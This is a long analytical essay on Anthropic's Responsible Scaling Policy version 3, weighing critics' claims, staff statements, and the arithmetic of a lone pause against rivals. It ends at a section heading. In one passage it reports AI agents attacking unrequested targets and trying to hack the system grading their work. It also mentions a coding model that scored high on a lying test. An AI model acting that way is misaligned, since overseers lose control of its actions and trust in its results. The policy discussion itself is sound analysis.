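Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, made the case at length in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on 1 April 2026. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had ended its experiment in restraining itself and that only a set of intentions remains, so outsiders have to decide how far they trust the people who hold them. Mowshowitz doesn't think those people are indifferent to safety, and expects them to do much better than their least careful rival. But Mowshowitz also expects them to release models, publicly and internally, almost regardless of which safeguards are ready, unless a release is obviously a terrible idea.

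Several people Zvi quotes go further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades, says AI companies abandon safety promises once keeping them requires a large sacrifice, and he could recall only one exception. The exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had promised an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Google then did not keep its side of the deal. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that self-regulation "is and has always been a farce".

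Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. She thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbots can do today. She took the February rewrite as an announcement that the company was "open for business".

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has supported two coalitions that hold a milder version of the view. Its Action Fund joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute in signing a September 2026 letter to US Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for binding standards and independent audits. The Center is also collecting signatures for Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online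 video makers. The campaign calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and argues that the race "punishes anyone who slows down and falls behind".

Neither coalition singles out Anthropic's scaling policy, and their arguments don't depend on thinking badly of the company. If companies that slow down lose ground to competitors, even well-meaning managers will find it hard to stop.

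Anthropic's leaders largely accept that this pressure exists. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement from 1,171 employees of AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, signed it, and so did Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The company and its critics disagree about what Anthropic would do if its own model were dangerous.

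### What Anthropic's staff said the policy meant

The critics' anger in February was mostly about Anthropic's earlier commitments. On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had warned that Anthropic might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also accepted that readers could easily have thought the policy bound Anthropic irrevocably, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

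Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied there that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound them to a mast. He had been pressing them about an earlier promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he believed the company had broken. Many of them denied that it had. He added that employees had said at various events that they were aiming for security against state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they couldn't achieve it. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself had always described a weaker commitment.

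Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more than Karnofsky did. He wrote that the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3 reflects. He called this "pretty poor judgement" and counted himself among those at fault. But he pointed out that no version explained what a "commitment" meant in a document that everyone expected to change.

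Hubinger's defence was narrower. He says that when he told a critic in 2023 that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", he meant that the policy stated them clearly, and he was not promising that they would never change. Zvi finds this hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the exchange. The distinction is logically fair, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic in 2023 would have cared much more about whether the conditions would stay in place.

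Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, suggested that Anthropic and its staff had used the stronger impression to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas thought the first had probably happened and agreed that the RSP had played some part in recruitment, but he disputed the last point. He wrote that the voluntary policies were supposed to make similar laws more likely, and that trying them out first would keep a bad idea from becoming a bad law.

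From these accounts, we can be fairly confident that the policy allowed revision and that many employees talked as if Anthropic would not use that freedom to remove the pause. Some of them had helped write the policy, so they were not simply repeating marketing, and they probably meant what they said. That is still worrying, because it suggests that sincere people at Anthropic could not predict what they would find reasonable two years later.

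### Breaking the promise knowingly

The bluntest version of the critics' view is that Anthropic's leaders would see that the policy required a stop and continue anyway, for the money. A lot would have to happen for them to do this. The condition would have to be so clear that they couldn't persuade themselves it was unmet. They would then have to deceive or overrule the board and the staff who would do the work, some of whom have said they would refuse. Version 3 of the policy also makes few promises that they could break.

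The closest thing to an example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% on MASK, a test of how readily models lie, although xAI's own policy set a limit of about half. Rather than admit a breach, xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with such models, since they act more independently. Anthropic has more of a reputation to lose than xAI, so it too would probably look for a reading of its policy that let it avoid admitting a breach.

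### Deciding each time that a pause is unnecessary

Anthropic might never pause even if everyone involved acts in good faith. Its leaders might look carefully at each model, find the evidence of danger inconclusive, and decide that continuing does more good than stopping.

This could go on indefinitely. Lovely wrote that once a company has decided that the race is better with it taking part, it can never decide not to race. Kaplan, defending the rewrite, said that if Anthropic stopped while others went ahead, it would "most likely lose relevance" as a company that understands the technology. He may be right, but that reason doesn't depend on how dangerous any particular model is, so Anthropic's leaders can give it again for the next model and the one after that.

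Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Under the old policy, a model that crossed a threshold could set off an alarm. Without thresholds, the danger may rise slowly, with no obvious moment to stop.

In a hypothetical example, managers compare each new model with the previous one and pause only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Ten models in a row each raise it by 0.4 points, so the managers never pause. They end up accepting 4 points of extra risk, which they might have rejected if someone had proposed it all at once. A fixed limit of 2 points on the total increase would have stopped them at the sixth model.

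A fixed limit works only if people can measure the risk, and Anthropic dropped its old thresholds partly because it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed them. But the same uncertainty makes the critics' argument more plausible, because it leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgment. Zvi thought that by the time of Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly before the policy rewrite, Anthropic was mostly asking whether its own arguments seemed reasonable.

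This version needs the fewest assumptions. It assumes only that the evidence is ambiguous and that the people judging it have something to gain by continuing, and both are already true. It is also the hardest version to prove, because leaders who keep deciding that a pause is unnecessary may be right. If Anthropic releases ten models and no catastrophe follows, that would be consistent with good judgment, but also with wishful thinking and luck.

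### Giving growth more weight

Over time, the people making the decision may change, or may have to answer to different people. New investors, directors and managers could favour growth a little more than those they replace or join. They could then amend the policy by the proper procedure, without violating it. Model Republic describes this as the most important lesson Anthropic offers lawmakers, because current laws cannot deal with a company that changes its own rules.

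The stock market listing gives this argument some force. In September, Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as struggling to balance safety research against building models that win customers, while both prepared to sell shares. OpenAI then said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work (Huamani and Chan, 2026), but Anthropic went ahead. Staff also have a financial stake. Habryka noted that the senior employees who had assured him about the RSP were by then worth at least tens of millions of dollars each.

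Ruben Bloom, another LessWrong writer, sees a pattern that began well before the listing. He says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push the frontier. By his account, the RSP became the reason not to worry after Anthropic abandoned that idea, and Anthropic then weakened the RSP. This evidence is limited because the earlier promise was mostly private. Habryka acknowledges that outsiders can't easily establish what anyone said, whereas the RSP left a public record.

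The February rewrite is also a poor example of investors taking over. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, pushed for the change because he thought rigid commitments were distorting safety work. Commercial pressure can influence people without their noticing, but that is the earlier argument about sincere judgment, which doesn't require growth-minded people to have gained power.

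In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that the largest AI companies, not just Anthropic, had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. Because these companies have different owners and cultures, competition explains their shared retreat better than a change of personnel at one of them.

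### What would count against the critics

Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it changed the policy in public. Leaders who planned to cheat would have had little reason to accept weeks of bad headlines first. Zvi thanked the company for saying in advance that it would not keep the old promise, which he thought was much better than changing the text just before a release. Habryka agreed that Anthropic was right to drop a policy he considered unworkable, but wanted people to hold it accountable for having made the promise.

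The openness had limits. Thomas says staff could follow early discussion of something like version 3 from January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. An open change is also good evidence only against a knowing breach, because sincere reconsideration or a gradual shift towards growth could each be expected to lead to an open and properly approved amendment.

The critics also have to say what would prove them wrong, and some make this difficult. Yudkowsky asks people to judge his cynicism only by how things end up, and not to count promises or early signs of hope. This protects him from premature refutation, but since Anthropic could always give way later, no amount of good conduct would ever settle the matter. Different conduct would count against each version of the view:

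| What the critics expect | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Leaders knowingly break the promise | Anthropic acknowledges that one of its duties to delay applies, and obeys it at great expense |
| Leaders sincerely decide each time that no pause is needed | They conclude that a model is too dangerous to train or use, and stop for many months while rivals continue |
| People who favour growth gain weight | Several years after the listing, Anthropic keeps or tightens a costly rule that large shareholders oppose |

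Some of Anthropic's conduct is evidence against the most cynical versions of this view. Zvi credits the company with standing by its beliefs in its confrontation with the US Department of War in early 2026. He concludes that an AI company is more likely to take a stand today than to keep a promise to take one later. That seems right, and it means a brave decision by the current leaders is weak evidence that a written policy would bind them.

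Zvi has committed to saying publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The training delay of November 2026 is the obvious candidate. It came when a newly listed company might be especially anxious to please investors. But a delay measured in weeks may not count as extended, and Zvi had not said how long or costly a pause would have to be.

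## The view that Anthropic should not pause alone

Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If so, even a company that cared only about safety might not pause, and we couldn't conclude from Anthropic's refusal to pause that it had put money ahead of safety.

### If the careful developer stops

Anthropic argues in the introduction to its current policy that the danger to society comes from all developers' models together, and one company controls only its own. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others kept training and releasing models with weak ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. Everyone might be safer if all developers slowed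 down, but a developer that slows down alone falls behind and may get none of the benefit. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The damage to research would probably be gradual, since a company that stops training new models can still study the ones it has. The argument is therefore stronger against a pause of several years than against one of a few months.

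### Why Anthropic dropped the old promise

When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said it had never expected to manage the most dangerous models alone. It had hoped that when its models reached an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to take precautions too.

Anthropic gave three reasons why this plan had failed. Ambiguous test results left it with only a weak case to present to others. The political climate had turned against regulation, and governments were prioritizing competitiveness and growth. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards it would need for the most capable models.

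Karnofsky expanded on the last reason in a personal post he published that day. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers by then, unless the company paused, perhaps for years, or restricted them so heavily that the effect was similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either alone.

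He also expected staff to write more honest risk assessments if an alarming conclusion no longer required the company to stop. That may be true, but the honesty would come from making alarming conclusions matter less, which is awkward for a safety policy.

Karnofsky's best argument is that Anthropic will probably see the danger well before it can convince others. If it paused then, he expects it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doubts that he could turn those circumstances into a reliable rule.

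### When stopping is the better bet

We can set out the disagreement with four numbers. Let a be the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic continues, and b the chance if it stops and others take the lead. Let c be the chance of a good outcome if its stop brings about a general slowdown, and q the chance that it does. Stopping is better when

qc + (1 − q)b > a

As long as c is greater than b, this is the same as

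q > (a − b) / (c − b)

All the figures below are illustrative. The first values of a and b come from a comment by RogerDearnaley on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post. Dearnaley supposed that things had about an 80% chance of going right if Anthropic moved quickly, and perhaps 60% if anyone else in the race did. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, Anthropic should stop only if others are more than two-thirds likely to follow. If others are 50% likely to follow, stopping gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is worse than the 0.8 from continuing.

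| Assumption | a | b | c | Stopping is better if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are much less careful | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Rivals are almost as careful | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 17% |
| The slowdown helps only a little | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 91% |
| The race is very dangerous whoever leads | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 11% |

In the second row, Anthropic risks only two percentage points by stopping, so even a small chance of a general slowdown justifies stopping. If a and b were equal, any chance would be enough. Someone who thinks Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals should therefore favor a lone pause much more than someone who thinks it is far safer, even if they agree about everything else.

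Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 fit the same calculation. Ambiguous tests and an unsympathetic government lower q. Safeguards that take years to build lower b, because the company would have little influence left after pausing that long.

### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Amodei wants the benefits of a general slowdown without the risk of stopping first. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason is about competition. The other two would apply even if every rival offered to pause, so his objection goes further than the collective action argument.

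Amodei does want development to slow down, however, and in September he wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that act with little supervision, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

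Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers couldn't have used the extra time well. Studying the dangers of advanced AI in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from what goes wrong. He believes that even an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

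His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company lets outsiders work inside it and check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination are legally difficult, so they would need government support.
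3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls on China.

Anthropic has already begun the first step by itself, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. That step could also make a joint slowdown more likely, because companies will be reluctant to slow down if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same.

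Public reactions to the plan were better than Anthropic's account of the political climate in February might have suggested. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed publicly by the evening of the day Amodei published it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government signed up. But by late November the White House had issued an accord recommending steps similar to embedded evaluation and set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Some of that change seems to have begun, which weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking nobody would follow a pause.

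But it is easy to support a slowdown that nobody has defined. In November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. A rival that praises the idea might still reject every specific limit.

Other critics think Amodei's version would be too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, but Amodei had seemed to him to propose slowing to about 50 km/h. After the November essay, Häggström thought the proposed speed was closer to 85.

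One of Amodei's proposals is a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, with high uncertainty. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If so, a slowdown on Amodei's terms would give a c much lower than 0.9.

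### Could a lone pause start a general one?

The formula treats stopping as permanent, but Anthropic could pause for a few months and resume if nobody followed. Suppose a pause that nobody else joins shrinks its lead and reduces the chance of a good outcome from 0.8 to 0.77. With c still at 0.9, trying a pause is worthwhile if q is above 23%, instead of 67%.

Lifland recommends something similar on a larger scale. AI research and development would pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the effort is serious. Negotiators would then try hard to reach an international deal. If they failed because China's leaders seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

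Leicht thinks it would be a blunder for Anthropic to pause and then resume in a worse position. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic might therefore lose its lead if it tried pausing for three months.

However, Amodei himself says a company in second place can still encourage others to improve their safety, though less powerfully, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic fell to second and kept its researchers, b might be considerably higher than the value assumed in the argument for continuing.

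Karnofsky also thinks other companies are more likely to accept a slowdown backed by regulation if they don't expect to win without one. A leading company can credibly offer to slow down along with the others, whereas one that has already stopped has less to offer. This is a good reason to stay competitive while making the offer, but it becomes a poor one if the company stays ahead for years and nobody ever accepts.

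### Every developer can use the argument

Any developer could say that it had to continue because its rivals were less careful. Suppose each of three companies believes the world is safer with itself in the lead than with either of the others. At most one can be right, but all three will continue. Each can then point to the other two as evidence that stopping alone would be futile.

Anthropic may be the one that is right, as its first place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking suggests. But it estimates a and b itself, and a small error in its own favour can change its decision. Suppose a is really 0.7, b is 0.6, c is 0.9 and there is an even chance that others would follow. Stopping gives 0.75, which is higher than 0.7, so Anthropic should stop. But if its leaders put a at 0.8, they will continue.

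The value of a is not fixed either. If Anthropic has to cut back on testing to keep up with a careless rival, its models become more dangerous and a falls towards b. The benefit of having the careful company in front depends on that company staying careful while it races.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei decide the pace at all, because his company is winning the race and was then preparing to sell shares. Anthropic concedes much of the principle, writing in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until such a body exists, Anthropic judges the arguments for its own models.

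### What Anthropic must disclose

Anthropic's most concrete safeguard against misuse of the argument is a duty to explain itself. The duty applies if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to the risk other developers' models already pose.

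Anthropic's Risk Report must then describe what the company knows about its competitors' capabilities and protections, and how the comparison with them affected its decision. The report must also discuss any benefits of continuing, and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

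Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal risk is small. This matters because small risks from many companies can add up to a large one. If ten companies each added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, each could truthfully say that nine tenths of the added risk would remain if it stopped.

These duties make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they don't require it to estimate how its rivals would respond to a pause. That estimate matters because the policy defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a pause by Anthropic might lead its rivals to slow down, some of the risk they pose is avoidable. Anthropic could therefore meet every disclosure requirement without publishing a value for q.

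## When rivals' conduct releases Anthropic from a pause

Every version of Anthropic's policy has allowed it to do less about a dangerous model if someone else behaved badly enough. In 2023, the other party had to be about to cause a global catastrophe. Since February 2026, neither of the policy's duties to delay applies if even one competitor has poor safeguards and a model nearly as capable as Anthropic's.

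### From a rogue state to an ordinary rival

Version 1.0 allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI with reckless speed. Anthropic (2023) said it would measure a model's danger against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks, not with other advanced AI systems. A model could later move to a lower safety level if defences against biological attack improved or the dangerous information spread by other means. A rival's language model already giving out the same information would not justify the move, though that is the excuse an ordinary company would be most tempted to use. Anthropic said it excluded other AI systems to avoid a "race to the bottom".

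A year later, in version 2.0, Anthropic let rivals' conduct count after all. A footnote to the sentence on how the board amends the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival without equivalent protections had crossed, or was about to cross, a capability threshold and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) keeps the footnote's wording.

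If Anthropic lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. But the footnote set no limit on how far the safeguards could fall and did not require Anthropic to restore them if the rival improved. Because the footnote belongs to the rule on amendments, the natural reading is that the board would have had to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

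Williams and Freund call this a broadening of the 2023 exception, which seems too mild. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, and now it was reserving the right to argue roughly that they would. The change log for version 2.0 lists many notable changes but omits this one.

Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. That is right, but the default was still demanding. If Anthropic did nothing, or couldn't tell what its rivals were doing, the full safeguards applied. Version 3 starts from a lower level, and Anthropic takes on more only if others do or if it has a clear lead. Zvi compares the old clause to breaking glass in an emergency, and says Anthropic now holds back only if everyone relevant signs on. That describes one of version 3's two duties quite well, but not the other, which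 applies when Anthropic is well ahead and doesn't depend on anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic has kept one part of its 2023 approach. In version 2.2, Anthropic judged whether a model could help attackers by comparing the model with the online resources of 2023. For the higher weapons threshold, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes the comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. So a rival's new model can reduce what Anthropic has to do about the danger from Claude, but it can't make Claude count as less dangerous under these thresholds.

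### Appendix A, row by row

The current rules are in Appendix A, a table of three scenarios, and have not changed since they first appeared in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Below, a "strong argument" means an argument that Anthropic or a competitor has contained catastrophic risk, similar to the kind Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

| Scenario | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do | What ends the duty |
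|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic has a strong argument, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument | Delay development and deployment as needed | Anthropic's overall protection is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
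| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Anthropic matches it |

The lead scenario depends on a forecast about every competitor at once, which is hard to make with confidence. Suppose there are five competitors, each with a 10% chance of building a highly capable model in the next six months. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Anthropic could therefore be fairly sure about each company separately and still be far from having clear evidence about all of them.

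This duty also ends much more easily than it begins. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence, but the duty stops when the company "no longer" believes that its lead is significant. A credible rumour of a rival's breakthrough could therefore be enough to end a delay, even though a rumour that all rivals were stuck could hardly start one.

The second scenario doesn't apply if a single relevant competitor is careless. It may not apply even if all of them are careful, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about how well other companies guard their models, and companies keep much of that confidential. If there are three relevant rivals and each has an independent 80% chance of being well protected, the chance that all three are is only about 51%. Anthropic writes that the commitments will work better if other developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety. The last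 competitor to show that its safeguards are good could then oblige Anthropic to stop until Anthropic caught up.

If every company adopted this appendix, two companies that were level with each other, with weak safeguards and no other competitor near, could both continue and still comply, because neither would be in the lead or face a well-protected rival. If one of them then built strong safeguards and proved it, the other would have to delay until it matched them. The arrangement could therefore lead both companies to strengthen their safeguards, and might be quite effective at keeping them strong, but it doesn't require either company to improve first.

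General upleveling is the least demanding of the three scenarios and the broadest. It isn't limited to highly capable models, so it would apply if a rival developed a better filter against weapons misuse. Williams and Freund welcome it as support for a race to the top. But a rival that designs its own chips might build security into them cheaply, and under the cost condition Anthropic would have no duty to copy a measure that cost it far more.

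Neither duty to delay applies when at least one rival is close and at least one relevant rival is poorly protected, although accidents seem most likely in this sort of race. Anthropic left this large gap on purpose because it thinks stopping alone in those conditions could make things worse.

Another gap arises when Anthropic can't tell whether a scenario applies. Version 3.4 then gives it no clear duty, though a cautious management could still delay. Under version 2.2, the safeguards stayed in force if Anthropic didn't know what its rivals were doing.

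### Dangerous models that trigger no delay

Because both duties to delay are limited to highly capable models, crossing a weapons threshold triggers neither of them.

A model might cross only the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons that could have consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. For such a model, Anthropic recommends industry-wide protection that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which probably means security at about RAND's level four. Anthropic itself plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses. ASL-3 security was designed mainly to stop thieves without state backing. Even if Anthropic alone had such a model, was a year ahead of everyone and had nothing better than ASL-3 security, Appendix A wouldn't require a delay.

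Version 2.2 was stricter here, at least on paper. Its higher weapons threshold differed somewhat and covered models that gave substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards, which the company would have had to define first.

Anthropic has a good reason to have a duty for automated research, which could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. But that does little to justify having no duty for weapons, since a model might become dangerous in biology well before it can replace Anthropic's researchers.

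For the lower weapons threshold, however, version 3 is firmer than its predecessor in one respect. The old footnote let Anthropic lower the safeguards for any threshold if a rival was reckless. The current promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections has no exception for competitors. Rivals' conduct now has less influence on the protections Anthropic has already built, and much more on whether it must wait for protections it hasn't built yet. Williams and Freund point out, though, that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep the ASL-3 promise.

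### Three invented cases

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's security would stop criminals but not a determined state, and the company can't make a strong argument that the model is safe. Better safeguards will take two years to build.

Under version 2.2, this model crosses the higher of two thresholds for automated research, which requires at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model only if it was well below the existing thresholds, or if ASL-3 safeguards were in place and it was well below the next ones. The invented model meets neither condition, so on a literal reading Anthropic couldn't even keep the weights. Under version 3.4, the model counts as highly capable, and what Anthropic must do depends on its competitors.

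| Case | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest rival is 12 months behind | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until the safety argument is strong or the lead is no longer significant |
| A rival with weak safeguards is two months behind | Stop, unless Anthropic lowers its required safeguards, acknowledges the overall risk and presses for US regulation | No duty to delay |
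| The only rival near the threshold is level with Anthropic and has strong safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic's protections match the rival's |

If Anthropic has a clear lead, both versions require it to stop, but possibly for different lengths of time. Suppose a lead is significant if it is more than three months. If the rival keeps advancing while Anthropic stands still, the lead falls to three months after nine months, and the duty to stop under version 3.4 ends 15 months before the safeguards are ready. If the rival is careful and no careless company is close, the duty to match competitors should then take over and keep Anthropic waiting. If the rival is careless, Anthropic is free to continue. Version 2.2 would also have let Anthropic continue once a careless rival was about to cross the threshold, but Anthropic would have had to choose to do so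 and accept the obligations that came with that choice.

The texts differ most when a careless rival is two months behind Anthropic. Two months must count as "soon", so Anthropic isn't in the lead under version 3.4. The second scenario doesn't apply either, because the rival's safeguards are weak, and they give Anthropic nothing to copy. Anthropic may still choose to pause, but it complies with the policy whether or not it does.

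Version 2.2 would probably have let Anthropic continue too, though the case for continuing is weaker. The footnote was based on the assumption that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. For two months, Anthropic would have the only model of its kind in the world, so its contribution would not be small. A strict reader might say that Anthropic should wait until the rival actually had such a model.

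Anthropic's obligations if it goes ahead have also changed. Version 2.2 required it to put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Version 3.4 only requires its Risk Report to describe such efforts, so Anthropic could comply by truthfully reporting that it had made very little effort.

The two versions are most alike when Anthropic has an equal and careful rival. Version 2.2 does not release Anthropic from the pause, because the rival has equivalent protections, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay until it catches up. But if a third company with poor security comes within reach of the threshold, version 3.4 no longer requires the delay, even if the first rival is as careful as before. Anthropic would still have to make a significant effort to copy that rival's affordable safeguards while it continued training.

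In all three cases, if the hypothetical model had crossed only a weapons threshold, version 3.4 would impose no duty to delay that depends on competitors' conduct.

### How large is Anthropic's lead?

Several observers think Anthropic is ahead. In April 2026 Zvi described it as "arguably" in the lead, and by September Karpf wrote that it was winning the AI race. Karpf's evidence is mostly commercial. Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

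None of this shows that Anthropic has the kind of lead that matters for Appendix A, which is the time until a competitor can also automate AI research. A company with a large lead in sales may be only weeks ahead in technology. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and in late 2026 the company at the top of public rankings was changing within weeks. The rankings are imperfect evidence because they cover only models that companies have made available. A rival might have a better model in-house, which makes it even harder for Anthropic to have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

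Even when the lead duty applies, it can require only a short delay if the lead is small. If Anthropic makes no progress during the delay and its nearest rival continues at the same speed, the longest delay the duty can require is the lead minus the smallest lead that counts as significant. Anthropic hasn't said what that smallest lead is.

| Lead at the start | Longest delay if "significant" means more than 1 month | More than 3 months | More than 6 months |
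|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None | None |
| 6 months | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| 12 months | 11 months | 9 months | 6 months |

So if Anthropic had a lead of a few months, the duty might require it to delay for several weeks, or not at all. Safeguards that take years to build would not be finished in that time.

One could reasonably object to judging the clause by today's leads, because Anthropic wrote it for the moment when AI begins to speed up its own development, and the first company to reach that point might pull away from the rest. Suppose Anthropic gets there three months before a rival and its progress doubles in speed. By the time the rival reaches the same point, Anthropic has made what used to be six months of progress, so the gap in ability has doubled. But if the rival then speeds up in the same way, it is still three months behind, so Anthropic's lead has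 grown in ability but not in time. The policy doesn't say which measure to use for a "significant lead", though the condition for starting the delay is about time, because it concerns what competitors will "soon" develop.

Rivals may not be far behind Anthropic in automating AI R&D either. In September, Amodei wrote that AI was starting to help build its successors across the industry, not only at Anthropic. So when Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the automated R&D threshold, it would have struggled to show that no competitor would soon do the same. The duty to match competitors probably didn't apply either, because it requires strong evidence that every relevant rival has contained catastrophic risk. The swarm incident at OpenAI is evidence against that, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

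The lead condition may therefore hold only rarely, and for short periods. An agreement among American companies to slow down could make it hold more often, since Anthropic would then have better reason to think its nearest rivals would not soon cross the threshold. Chinese developers would still count as competitors. Amodei estimates that they are rarely more than 12 months behind, so with a significant lead defined as more than three months, the duty would rarely last longer than nine months. The American lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary.

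## Who decides that the safeguards are good enough

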